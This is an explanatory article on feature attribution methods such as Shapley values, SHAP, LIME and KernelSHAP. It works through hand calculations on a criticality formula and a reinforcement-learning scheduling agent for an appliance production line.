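# Feature attribution: explaining a model's output through inputs such as demand and buffer content

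## What a feature attribution is, and the factory example

Feature attribution is a way of explaining a single output of a predictive model by giving each input a number that measures how much it contributed to that output. For example, if a bank's credit model rejects an applicant, a feature attribution might attribute most of the rejection to a short credit history and a little to income. Developers use these numbers to look for errors in a model, and companies use them to explain a model's decisions to the people who work with it.

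Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for computing feature attributions, and two methods can give quite different results for the same output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace much of this disagreement to mathematical choices within each method that users rarely see.

### The basic terms

Here, a model is any function that takes a fixed list of numbers, called features, and returns a number, called its output. One feature might be the demand for a product over the next 24 hours. The function may be a one-line formula or a neural network with millions of learned weights. In the notation used here, f is the model, x is the list of feature values in the case being explained, and f(x) is the output. An attribution method returns one number for each of the d features, written φ₁ to φ_d. A negative number usually means that the feature pulled the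 output down, though Subhash, Chen and colleagues point out in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) that some methods assign only weights of zero or more.

To speak of a contribution is to compare. High demand raises an output relative to some lower demand, and so an additive method needs a reference: a second input, or a set of inputs, that stands for the ordinary or neutral case. Call it x′. The method then has the difference f(x) − f(x′) to divide among the features. Many methods guarantee that the shares add up to exactly this difference, a property known as completeness:

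φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′)

Feature attributions describe the model, and only indirectly the part of the world it represents. A large attribution for demand means that the demand figure moved the output a good deal, but it does not show what would happen on a shop floor if customers ordered more. Sarpong and Commey distinguish attribution from causal analysis for this reason, and they consider confusing the two a major source of misreading in high-stakes settings.

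An attribution explains a single output. In a draft technical specification on explainability, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC (2025) call an explanation local if it describes how a model reached a single prediction, and global if it describes how the model's predictions come about in general. People often build a global summary by averaging many local attributions, which is convenient but loses information. Suppose demand for a product gets an attribution of +3 in half of a model's decisions and −3 in the other half. The average is 0, the same as for a feature with no influence. Averaging the absolute values gives 3, which shows that demand matters but hides the direction of its effect.

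Some models need no separate explanation because a person can read them directly. In a linear regression with a handful of features, the prediction is the sum of the feature values times their coefficients, plus a constant. A short decision tree is just as readable. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, describes such models as interpretable by design and uses the term post hoc for methods applied to a model after training. By the chapter's strict standard, a regression with hundreds of features is not entirely interpretable, because a person can read each coefficient but can hardly take in the whole model. A single prediction from a neural network can take millions of multiplications, which nobody can follow from input to output, so any explanation in terms of the inputs has to be post hoc.

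A post hoc explanation is a calculation separate from the model's own, so it can be wrong about the model. An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model computes its output. It is plausible if it agrees with what a person expects, whether or not it is faithful.

An explanation can have either property without the other. A planner may find it reasonable that low stock drove a scheduling decision when the network responded to something else, and a faithful explanation of a badly trained network ought to look odd. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes the same point about language models, whose fluent and persuasive explanations can miss the computations behind an answer. According to *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026), the researchers Jacovi and Goldberg, who distinguished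 the two properties, argued that only faithfulness can be evaluated without human judgement. An expert's approval is therefore good evidence that an explanation is plausible but rather weak evidence that it is faithful.

### The scheduling agent

The running example is a scheduling program for a production line at the German appliance maker Miele. Müller, Grumbach and Kattenstroth (2024) built the program and described it in *Reinforcement Learning for Two-Stage Permutation Flow Shop Scheduling*. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Production Scheduling via Explainable AI* (Fischer, Hüsener and colleagues, August 2024) aims to explain the program's decisions in terms that production planners can use.

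The line has two stages. A single pre-assembly station makes eight types of semi-finished products, one product at a time. These wait in a buffer with limited room until one of four final-assembly stations needs them. Each final-assembly station follows its own preset schedule. If the next product on that schedule isn't in the buffer, the station stands idle until one arrives. Switching the pre-assembly station from one type to another takes setup effort, which depends on both the old type and the new one.

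The remaining decision, which comes up repeatedly, is which type the pre-assembly station should make next. Frequent switching keeps every type in stock but requires a lot of setup, while long runs of one type reduce setups but risk letting another type run out.

An agent trained by reinforcement learning makes this decision. During training, the agent picks an action in a simulation of the factory, receives a number called the reward, and picks again in the resulting situation, without ever being given the correct decisions. A training algorithm adjusts the agent's neural network so that actions leading to more reward in the long run become more likely. In a follow-up experiment on the same line, Müller, Grumbach and Sabatelli (2024), in *Smaller Batches, Bigger Gains?*, trained ten agents under the standard settings, and each needed between roughly 580,000 and 1.2 million decisions to finish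 training. The trained network is the model to explain. It takes in a description of the current situation, and its outputs determine how likely the agent is to choose each action.

That description consists of 33 numbers.

| Group of features | How many | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Demand, next 24 hours | 8 | For each type, the quantity needed in the next 24 hours beyond what the buffer already holds |
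| Demand, rest of the planning period | 8 | The same for all the time left in the plan, which covers one working week |
| Buffer duration | 8 | For each type, how long the stock in the buffer will last if the pre-assembly station makes no more of it |
| Buffer fill level | 1 | Everything in the buffer as a share of its capacity |
| Last product made | 8 | 1 for the type that the station made last, 0 for the other seven |

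The agent has eight actions, one for each type, and each action commits the station to a lot of 50 units. Müller and colleagues remark that if the final stations still need 51 units of a type, the station has to make two lots, and 49 units go into the buffer with no immediate use while more urgent types wait. The software blocks any type that the final stations no longer need before the end of the plan, so the agent cannot choose it regardless of the network's output.

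The agent has two aims in strict order: first to avoid idle time at the final stations, then to keep setup effort low. The obvious reward would be a penalty for each minute of idle time plus a penalty for each setup. The trouble is delay. A bad choice now leads to an idle station only some time later, after many other choices, and the training algorithm has difficulty telling which of them was to blame. The developers therefore penalised an early warning sign in place of idle time itself. They called it criticality and defined it as a product's demand over the next 24 hours divided by its buffer duration. It is high when the factory needs a lot of something and has little of it left. With this substitution the reward for each decision is

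reward = − criticality penalty − low-stock penalty − α × setup effort

The low-stock penalty applies when a type's buffer duration falls below 30 minutes, and the weight α sets how much setups count. Müller and colleagues followed the order of the two aims in training. They held α at zero until the agent's idle time averaged less than 100 seconds per simulated run, and only then let setups count.

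A decision in Fischer and colleagues' data illustrates the logic of the reward. The station had just been making product 5, which had no unmet demand for the next 24 hours and a comfortable buffer duration of 0.522 on the agent's scale. Product 8 had a demand of 0.191 and a buffer duration of only 0.174, which makes its criticality about 1.1. The agent switched to product 8, even though this required a setup.

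However, criticality is not among the network's 33 inputs, which include demand and buffer duration separately. Fischer and colleagues assume that the network learned to combine these two into something like criticality. This is reasonable given the reward, but it is still an assumption about the inside of the network.

Fischer and colleagues explained the agent with feature attributions because their readers were production planners, who want to know why the agent made a particular plan. Planners already reason in terms of demand and buffer content, so they need little help to interpret a number attached to each of those quantities. Fischer and colleagues decided against a technical account of the whole network, which a developer hunting for a bug might prefer. They also decided against counterfactual explanations, which would tell a planner what would have to be different for the agent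 to choose another product. They acknowledge that people tend to find counterfactual explanations easy to understand, though these can be hard to produce when a model has many possible inputs.

This is a good reason to try the approach, though it rests on intuition. The team did not test whether the explanations helped planners. They applied two attribution methods, summarised the results for each of the eight actions instead of explaining individual decisions, and compared the summaries with what someone who knows the factory would expect.

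### A formula to work by hand

Nobody can check an attribution for 33 inputs and a neural network with pencil and paper. The criticality formula has only two inputs, and its workings are in plain view:

criticality = demand / buffer duration

The buffer duration must be greater than zero. Suppose the case to explain is a product with a demand of 12 units over the next 24 hours and enough stock in the buffer for 2 hours, so its criticality is 12 / 2 = 6. The reference is the usual situation, in which demand is 4 units and the stock lasts 4 hours, so criticality is 4 / 4 = 1. These are round numbers chosen to simplify the arithmetic and do not come from the factory's data.

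The formula comes from the agent's reward, not its network. An attribution for criticality therefore divides up a quantity that the developers wrote into the training. It cannot show how much weight the trained network gives to demand or stock when it picks product 8 over product 5, and the network might well treat them differently than the formula does. The formula is useful because its calculation is fully known, so anyone can see exactly what an attribution method does with it.

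Criticality has risen from 1 to 6. How much of this increase of 5 is due to the higher demand, and how much to the shorter buffer duration?

The answer would be easy for a linear formula. Suppose the factory measured urgency as 2 × demand − buffer duration. Urgency would then be 22 in the case to explain and 4 in the usual state, a difference of 18. Demand is up by 8 and counts double, which accounts for 16. Buffer duration is down by 2, which accounts for the other 2. The shares add up to the full difference, and the order in which one considers the two changes doesn't matter. *Methods Overview* describes essentially the same method for linear regression, multiplying each feature value by its coefficient and then subtracting the feature's average effect.

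The recipe doesn't work for criticality because criticality is a ratio. The table adds two mixed states, in which only one input differs from its usual value.

| State | Demand | Buffer duration | Criticality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual state (the reference) | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Only demand has changed | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Only buffer duration has changed | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Case to explain | 12 | 2 | 6 |

The change in demand alone raises criticality by 2, and the change in buffer duration alone raises it by 1. Together they raise it by 5, which is 2 more than the sum of their separate effects. The extra 2 arises because halving the buffer duration doubles criticality, so it adds more when demand is already high.

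An attribution method has to allocate those 2 points between demand and buffer duration. If they all go to demand, the attributions are 4 for demand and 1 for buffer duration, and a planner would conclude that the problem is mostly demand. If they all go to buffer duration, the attributions are 2 for demand and 3 for buffer duration, and the planner would look at the stock first. Both divisions add up to 5, so both satisfy completeness, and choosing between them requires another rule. The Shapley value, for example, averages over the different orders in which the inputs can be changed.

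## Choosing the output to explain and the reference to compare with

In the criticality example, the output to explain was criticality, and the reference was the usual state of 4 units and 4 hours. For a trained network, someone has to choose both before any method can compute an attribution. The network has eight outputs, each of which can be explained in several forms, and it doesn't define a normal situation to use as the reference. A poor choice of output or reference can spoil the result, however good the method is.

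### Scores and probabilities

A network that chooses among actions usually computes a raw score for each one and then converts the scores into probabilities. The standard conversion, softmax, raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. With only two actions, the probability of the first depends on nothing but its lead, which is its own score minus the other one:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−lead))

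Suppose product 8 leads product 5 by 4 points, and a lower demand figure would cut the lead to 3. The probability of choosing product 8 would fall only from 0.982 to 0.953. If the lead rose from 0 to 1, the probability would rise from 0.5 to 0.731, a change about eight times as large. A one-point change has less effect when the probability is near 0 or 1, which is called saturation.

Saturation distorts attributions most when several features support the same decision, because removing any one of them barely changes the output. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, describes a language model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers. Given a note about a man with sudden facial droop and slurred speech, the model returned a probability of 0.987 that he needed immediate care. Deleting any single word changed this probability by less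 than 0.01, and the five words with the largest effects included "glasses" and "arrived", which have nothing to do with a stroke. Tiny attributions for a confident decision, with irrelevant features near the top, are a typical sign of a saturated output.

One remedy is to explain the log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), which for two actions equals the lead. SHAP, a family of methods and a software package for estimating Shapley values, offers this as a standard option. In the stroke example, SHAP ranked "droop", "slurred" and "sudden" highest when applied to the log-odds. But all three were also in its top five when it was applied to the probability, so most of the improvement came from removing words in groups instead of one at a time.

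Delaunay found no consistent advantage for log-odds on ordinary text. Log-odds did better on artificial rules in which either of two words was enough to trigger a decision, and worse on rules that required both. They also exaggerate small changes at very low probabilities. No planner would notice a rise from 0.0001 to 0.001, but it adds 2.3 to the log-odds, more than twice as much as the rise from 0.5 to 0.731.

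For models with several classes, Sarpong and Commey define the output as the raw score of one class. This can mislead when the agent chooses among eight products, because adding the same amount to all eight scores leaves every probability unchanged. A feature that raises all the scores equally would get a large attribution for product 8 without making the agent more likely to choose it. The log-odds of product 8 against all other products avoid this problem, as does the difference between its score and that of one alternative. Delaunay prefers the log-odds because the choice of alternative can be arbitrary. In the factory it often isn't, since the station is already set up for some product. If that is product 5 and a planner asks why the agent switched to product 8, the natural output to explain is the score of product 8 minus that of product 5.

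Two attribution methods are comparable only if they explain the same output. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) makes this a condition of its comparisons, because otherwise a disagreement between methods may only reflect the difference between the outputs.

### Behaviour, outcome and prediction

People want to know more about an agent than the probability of an action. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) distinguishes three targets of explanation. Behaviour is the agent's choice of action. Outcome is the return it obtains, the total reward from that point on. Prediction is an estimate of that return, made by the agent or an observer.

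Their main example is a vehicle that follows road signs through a city. Each sign has two features, a direction and a distance. The first sign points right and shows 10 miles, and the second points left and shows 2 miles. The vehicle turns right, then left, and reaches its destination. Every turn costs 1 point and arrival earns 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. A left turn at the first junction would also have led to the destination by an equally long route, but a wrong turn at the second takes the vehicle off the map.

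To compute the attributions, Beechey and colleagues work out how the vehicle behaves when both features are known, when only one is, and when neither is. When a feature is unknown, they average over the situations that fit what is known. The vehicle visits the two junctions equally often, so with neither feature known it turns right half the time. Either feature alone identifies the junction, so the two always get equal shares.

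| Junction | Target | Both features known | Neither known | Direction | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Behaviour (probability of turning right) | 1 | 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| First | Outcome (return obtained) | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| First | Prediction (return expected) | 8 | 8.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Second | Behaviour (probability of turning left) | 1 | 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Second | Outcome (return obtained) | 9 | 4 | +2.5 | +2.5 |
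| Second | Prediction (return expected) | 9 | 8.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

At the first junction, the same two features have positive, zero and negative attributions depending on what is being explained, and all three are correct. The sign makes the vehicle turn right. It doesn't change the return the vehicle gets, because both routes are equally good. It lowers the expected return, because it shows that the vehicle is still at the far junction. At the second junction, the sign has a large effect on the outcome, since a vehicle that guessed would leave the map half the time and average only 4.

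These targets are easy to mix up because many training algorithms produce a second network that estimates the return, and SHAP runs on that network just as readily. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, criticised earlier studies for applying SHAP to such estimates to explain agents. In one of their test cases, an agent on a small grid moves north from every position. An attribution of its estimated return still assigns −0.5 to one coordinate, although knowing that coordinate changes neither the agent's moves nor its return.

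Fischer and colleagues explained the agent's behaviour, which suits a planner who asks why it chose product 8. Attributions for the choice of product can't explain an outcome, such as why a final-assembly station stood idle on Thursday.

Outcomes are also the hardest target to compute. An exact calculation needs a value for every subset of the features, and each value is an average over all the situations the agent can be in. The largest example in the 2025 framework, a small game of Minesweeper, has 16 features and about 175,000 situations, and is reportedly near the limit of what is feasible. The factory agent has 33 features, so it has about 131,000 times as many subsets as the Minesweeper example.

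Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, replace the exact calculation with trained networks. One network learns to estimate the action probabilities when some features are missing, and another learns to produce the attributions for any situation directly. A final correction spreads any shortfall equally over the features so that the attributions add up to the correct total. Both networks can keep training while the agent learns. To explain outcomes, the method must also estimate, for every situation and every subset of features, the return of an agent that lacks some features in that situation and acts normally everywhere else. Recorded data may contain few examples of such an agent, and collecting new data requires more runs in the environment. Beechey and Şimşek prove that a perfectly trained network would give the exact values, but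 real networks add errors, so the user has to consider the accuracy of both.

Sometimes the output to explain is a pattern across many decisions. In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) describe a music recommender that plays the same song for 10% of requests. Each choice is reasonable by itself, but the pattern is strange. They propose measuring such a pattern with one number, computed from the agent's action probabilities, and then explaining that number. For the factory, the number could be the average probability, over a fixed set of situations, that the agent abandons product 5 while demand for it remains. They outline how existing methods could be adapted to explain such numbers but have not built such a method.

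### The reference

Compared with the usual state, criticality rises from 1 to 6, and the rise is attributed partly to demand and partly to buffer duration. The attributions change if the reference is a busy day, when demand is 12 units and the stock lasts 4 hours. Criticality on that day is 12 / 4 = 3, so the difference to explain is only 3. Demand is 12 in both states, so its attribution is 0 and buffer duration gets all 3 points.

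Both answers are right. The first explains why the product is more critical than usual, and the second why it is more critical than on other busy days. But a planner who saw "demand: 0" without the reference would conclude that demand doesn't matter, when the value is zero only because demand is just as high in the reference. A zero for a feature that everyone considers important is a good reason to check whether the feature has the same value in the reference.

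Software often uses a reference of all zeros by default, which Sarpong and Commey report for many gradient methods. For criticality this gives 0 / 0, which is undefined, so the calculation stops. A neural network given 33 zeros would still return eight scores, but for a factory with an empty buffer, no demand and no product made last, which is unlike anything in its training data. The attributions would still add up to the difference from the output at that meaningless reference, so checking completeness would not reveal the problem. It is better to examine the reference itself by asking a planner whether such a situation could occur and checking what the model would do in it.

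The average of the data may not describe a possible situation either. If the station last made product 5 in half the cases and product 8 in the other half, the average has 0.5 for both, a state no real station has ever been in. The output for the average input is also not the same as the average output. Take two background cases with a demand of 4 units, one with stock for 4 hours and one with stock for 1 hour. Their criticalities are 1 and 4, with an average of 2.5. The average input has stock for 2.5 hours and a criticality of 1.6. The amount to divide is therefore 3.5 when starting from the average output and 4.4 when starting from the output for the average input.

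Comparing the case with a sample of real situations, called background data, avoids using an impossible average as the reference. The method compares the case with each situation in the sample and averages the results, although some methods still combine values from different situations. DeepSHAP, the version of SHAP for neural networks that Fischer and colleagues used, needs such a sample, and they cite research showing that its results become more stable as the sample grows. A large sample may not help if the software doesn't use all of it. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* warns that the SHAP package can silently pick 100 random rows from a larger sample, and overrides this setting.

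The content of the sample matters as much as its size. Fischer and colleagues had 103 recorded decisions, and in most of them the agent made product 5. A background drawn from these decisions would make a long run of product 5 the norm, so there would be little to explain about another such run, while a switch to product 8 would look exceptional. That might be the right comparison for a planner who wants to know why the agent interrupted a run.

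The choice of output affects the reference too, as *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out. Suppose the background has two equally common cases with log-odds of 0 and 4. Their average log-odds are 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.881. Their probabilities are 0.5 and 0.982, which average 0.741. The reference therefore depends on whether the analyst averages before or after converting log-odds to probabilities.

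The same work explains loan refusals by comparing the applicant with one who would be approved. This reference fits the question, though it isn't typical, because a rejected applicant wants to know how they differ from someone the lender would accept. A planner who asks why the agent switched could likewise use as reference a similar situation in which the agent stayed with product 5.

### Averages and summary plots

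Signed attributions can cancel in an average, as the +3 and −3 for demand did earlier, and for behaviour this can be unavoidable. Beechey and colleagues prove that, with their definition, every feature's signed attributions average to zero over the situations the agent encounters. Each attribution measures how far a known value moves the probability away from the agent's own average, and these movements balance out over all its situations. In the road-sign example, the direction has an attribution of +0.25 for turning right at the first junction and −0.25 at the second. A table of such averages would be all zeros for any agent, good or bad. Attributions for predictions also average to zero, but those for outcomes need not, because their starting point is not an average over the agent's situations.

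With other references, a signed average can be informative, but it needs a second statistic to show whether positive and negative values cancel. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* also gives the share of examples that have the majority sign. For the +3 and −3 case, that share is 50%, the lowest possible.

The more common solution is to average the absolute values, as *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) does to rank the features of three models. This hides the direction of an effect and can give a low rank to a feature that is rarely active. For example, a feature with an attribution of 6 in one decision out of 100 and zero in the rest averages 0.06, so it ranks below a feature that has an attribution of 0.1 in every decision but never changes the outcome.

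A SHAP summary plot shows individual decisions. Each row is a feature, with the most important on average at the top. Each dot is one decision. A dot to the right of zero means the feature favoured the action, and a dot to the left means it counted against it. The colour shows the feature's value, from blue for low to red for high, so red means 1 for a feature that is either 0 or 1.

In Fischer and colleagues' plot for product 5, dots on the right count in favour of making product 5. The red dots in the row for having just made product 5 are on the right, so having just made it favours making it again. The blue dots in the row for its buffer duration are also on the right, so a low buffer duration favours making it too. Having just made product 8 mostly counts against making product 5, but two dots in that row are on the right, which an average would not show.

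Dots of one colour sometimes fall on both sides of zero. In the plot for product 2, high buffer durations for product 8 have negative, zero and positive attributions, and Fischer and colleagues decline to interpret them. Such a spread isn't necessarily an error, because a dot's colour shows only the feature's own value, while its attribution can also depend on other features. In the criticality formula, for example, the same high demand adds more when the stock is short.

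Checking the axis scale before interpreting the pattern also helps. Plotting software usually stretches the axis to fit the dots, so negligible attributions can look as striking as large ones.

The choice of output matters most for actions that the agent rarely takes. Fischer and colleagues also used Input × Gradient, which multiplies each feature's value by the slope of the output. The largest attribution was −0.17 for product 5 but about 0.00000005 for product 2, which the agent never made. They judged the values for product 2 too small to interpret. Saturation would produce this result if the explained output is a probability, because the slope of a probability p is the slope of its log-odds multiplied by p × (1 − p). That factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about one in a million when p is one in a million. In that case, the tiny values mean that no recorded situation brought product 2 close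 to selection, but the network may still use demand and stock when it scores product 2.

Switching to log-odds would make the numbers larger, which might help a developer who wonders why the agent never makes product 2. But some of the outputs may not be worth explaining. In the recorded data, products 3, 4 and 6 had no unmet demand for the rest of the plan, so the software probably blocked them regardless of the network's scores. Yet one attribution for product 3 reached −0.066, about as large as any for product 7, which the agent did make. If the software blocked product 3, that attribution explains a score that had no effect on the schedule.

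Product 7 is a harder case, because its few appearances were real decisions. Only one dot in its summary plot supports the idea that having just made product 7 favours making it again, which is too little evidence to establish a pattern. Fischer and colleagues conclude that DeepSHAP works better for frequent actions than for rare ones, and suggest collecting more data. The most useful new data would be situations in which product 7 was a serious option, whether or not the agent chose it.

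## Dividing the output among the inputs with Shapley values

The simplest way to attribute an output is to reset one feature at a time to its reference value and measure how far the output falls. In the criticality example, resetting demand from 12 units to 4 lowers criticality from 6 to 2, so demand gets 4. Resetting the buffer duration from 2 hours to 4 lowers criticality from 6 to 3, so buffer duration gets 3. These add up to 7, but resetting both features lowers criticality by only 5. The method counts 2 points twice because they depend on both changes, and either reset removes them.

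The method can also miss most of the output. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) told people a story about three men who win money based on the best score among them. The men score 5, 4 and 0, so they win $5. Without the best scorer they would have won $4, so the method credits him with $1. Leaving out either of the others changes nothing, so both get $0, and $4 of the winnings is left unassigned. Deleting single words from the stroke note failed for the same reason.

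Resetting inputs one at a time takes only 34 runs of the factory network per decision. Each reset correctly shows how the output would change if that input alone had its reference value, but these changes are not shares of a total.

### Averaging over orders

To get shares that add up to the total change in output, one can change the features one after another from their reference values to their values in the case, and credit each feature with the change at its step. If demand changes first, criticality goes from 1 to 3 and then to 6, which gives 2 to demand and 3 to buffer duration. If buffer duration changes first, criticality goes from 1 to 2 and then to 6, which gives 1 to buffer duration and 4 to demand. Whichever feature changes last gets the 2 extra points from the interaction.

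An input's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. Demand gets (2 + 4) / 2 = 3 and buffer duration gets (3 + 1) / 2 = 2.

Lloyd Shapley introduced this average in 1953 for game theory, where a group of players earns a joint payoff. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, describes it as an advance assessment of a player's prospects in a game. In a feature attribution, the features are the players and the output is the payoff. Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko explained individual predictions this way before Lundberg and Lee published SHAP. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing attribution methods produce explanations of the same form, a constant plus one number for each feature that is present. They also showed that the Shapley value is the only explanation of this form with certain desirable properties.

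The general formula for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every subset S of the features that leaves out i, including the empty one. The number of features is d, |S| is the number of features in S, and S ∪ {i} is S with i added. The exclamation mark is the factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! = 1. The value function v(S) gives the output when only the features in S are known. In this example, unknown features take their reference values. There are other options, and the choice matters when features depend on each other.

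The second bracket is what feature i adds to the output once the features in S are known. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, both possible subsets have a weight of 1/2. The four outputs are 1 with neither feature known, 3 with only demand known, 2 with only buffer duration known and 6 with both, so

demand: 1/2 × (3 − 1) + 1/2 × (6 − 2) = 3

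buffer duration: 1/2 × (2 − 1) + 1/2 × (6 − 3) = 2

With more features the weights become very uneven. Each size of subset gets the same total weight, which is 1/33 for the factory network. The empty subset is the only one of its size, so it has a weight of 1/33, while the roughly 601 million subsets that contain 16 of the other 32 features share the same total. The few very small and very large subsets therefore each have far more weight than the rest, and most methods for estimating Shapley values exploit this.

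### The properties behind the formula

Averaging over orders may look like an arbitrary compromise, but it is the only rule with these four properties:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the output minus the reference output.
- **Symmetry:** two features that add the same amount to every subset get the same attribution.
- **Zero for an unused feature:** a feature that never changes the output gets 0.
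- **Additivity:** if the output is the sum of two parts, a feature's attribution is the sum of its attributions for the parts.

Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* gives only three conditions, because the first of them combines completeness with the rule for unused features.

The criticality example shows why these properties leave only one answer. Any value function is a sum of bonuses, each added only when every feature in a particular group is known. Starting from the reference, criticality has a bonus of 2 for demand, 1 for buffer duration and 2 for the pair. Additivity lets us divide each bonus separately. Features outside the group get nothing, and by symmetry and completeness the members share the bonus equally. Demand therefore gets 2 + 1 = 3, and buffer duration gets 1 + 1 = 2.

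Giving an unused feature zero is reasonable, although whether a feature counts as unused can depend on how the value function treats unknown features. Completeness is also reasonable, but it forces the interaction into the numbers for single features. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) proposes SHAP interaction values, which report pairs separately. For criticality, these values are 2 for demand, 1 for buffer duration and 2 for the combination. This is more informative than 3 for demand and 2 for buffer duration, but 33 features have 528 pairs, which is too many to show a planner.

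Symmetry is easier to dispute. Suppose a large order arrived on Monday and the stock ran low on Tuesday. A planner could reasonably follow the sequence of events and give 2 points to demand and 3 to buffer duration. Another planner, who can replenish stock but can't influence demand, might also want to assign the whole interaction to buffer duration. The equal split ignores both the order of events and what the planner can control.

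People seem to find this division natural in simple cases. Lundberg, Erion and Lee showed 34 people a small decision tree in which having both a fever and a cough raised a patient's risk from 20 to 80, and participants most often split the 60 points equally between the two symptoms. In the story of the three men, the Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0, and Lundberg and Lee found that people's answers agreed with these much better than with those of two rival methods. Such studies show that the division is plausible for a handful of inputs, but not that it is a good way to summarise a network with 33.

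Additivity is mathematically convenient, but most readers wouldn't ask for it in an explanation. It is useful for the agent's reward, which is a sum of penalties, because the attributions for each penalty add up to those for the reward. It doesn't help with the agent's probabilities, since softmax is not a sum.

Lundberg and Lee reach the same formula without assuming additivity. Building on a 1985 result by the economist Peyton Young, they rely instead on consistency, which requires that a feature's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to every subset as before. Saabas's older method for decision trees breaks this rule because it follows only the order of the tree's splits. For example, one tree splits on fever first and returns 80 for patients with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else, with all four combinations equally common. A second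 tree adds 10 points for every patient with a cough and splits on cough first. For a patient with both symptoms, Saabas's method lowers the cough's attribution from 40 to 25, although the cough matters more in the second tree. The cough's Shapley value rises from 30 to 35.

These properties don't determine which output to explain, which reference to use or what it means for a feature to be unknown. Sarpong and Commey stress that the formula is unique only after someone chooses the value function. They also cite counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, which show that the properties don't make Shapley values reliable for deciding which features to drop from a model.

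### The cost of an exact answer

The formula needs the output for every subset of the features. Two features have 4 subsets, but 33 have 2³³, or about 8.6 billion. If a computer ran the factory network a million times per second, explaining one decision would take about 2.4 hours with a single reference and about 10 days with 100 background situations. Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond 20 features, which have about a million subsets.

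A well-chosen reference can considerably reduce the number of model runs. When the reference is a single situation, any feature with the same value in both situations gets 0, and leaving it out doesn't affect the other attributions. Two factory situations can differ in at most two of the eight inputs for the last product made, so at most 27 of the 33 inputs need to be included. If a planner compares a switch to product 8 with a situation that differs in only 12 inputs, the exact attributions take 4,096 runs.

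### Sampling orders

When an exact calculation is impractical, the most direct way to estimate Shapley values is to sample random orders of the features. The program starts at the reference, switches the features to their actual values one at a time in a random order, and records how much the output changes at each step. It repeats this with other orders and averages the changes for each feature. For the factory network and a single reference, each order takes 32 new runs, because all orders share the runs for the reference and the explained case.

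Sampling orders requires no assumptions about the model. The estimates are right on average, but a small sample can be badly off. With four random orders for criticality, there is a 1 in 16 chance that demand changes first every time. Demand would then get 2 and buffer duration 3, which reverses their ranking. There is also a 1 in 4 chance of a tie at 2.5 each. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving the error takes four times as many orders.

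A completeness check can't detect this error, because the steps in any order add up to exactly the right total, and so do their averages, however few orders the program has tried.

An easy improvement is to follow each random order with its reverse. For criticality, an order and its reverse are the only two orders, so the answer is exact. In models with more features, reversal removes all the error from interactions between two features, because each comes after the other in one of the two orders. Interactions among three or more features can still cause errors.

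### From LIME to KernelSHAP

LIME, a method that Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, instead relies on the idea that a complicated model may be roughly linear near a single case. A simple linear model, which *midr* (2025) calls a local surrogate, can then stand in for it there. LIME creates many altered versions of the case, runs the model on each, and fits a linear regression that gives more weight to versions closer to the original. The regression's coefficients are the attributions, and an optional penalty keeps the regression simple.

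For text and images, the regression's inputs record only whether each word or patch of the image is present, not the original values. Applied to criticality in this way, the regression must fit four states, with outputs of 1, 3, 2 and 6. No linear formula can match all four because of the 2-point interaction, so the result depends on how much weight each state gets.

| Weight with both features known | Weight with one known | Weight with neither known | Demand | Buffer duration | Sum |
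|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3.33 | 2.33 | 5.67 |
| Infinite | 1 | Infinite | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Ignoring the reference gives the same 4 and 3 as resetting one feature at a time. Weights that fall gradually with distance from the case, as in LIME, give something in between. Infinite weights force the regression to match the case and the reference exactly, and the coefficients are then the Shapley values. (Equal weights for all four states would also give 3 and 2. In general, however, they produce a different quantity from game theory, the Banzhaf value, which need not satisfy completeness.)

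Lundberg and Lee proved that a suitable weighting turns the regression into Shapley values for any number of features. A subset S that is neither empty nor complete gets the weight

(d − 1) / ( number of subsets of size |S| × |S| × (d − |S|) )

The empty and complete subsets get infinite weight, so in practice the regression must reproduce their outputs exactly. Lundberg and Lee learned while writing the paper that an equivalent result already existed in econometrics. For the factory network, a subset with one known feature has about 300 million times the weight of a subset with 16 known features. This makes sense because a subset with one known feature shows what that feature does by itself, and a subset with one unknown feature shows what its absence does, while subsets in the middle mix many effects.

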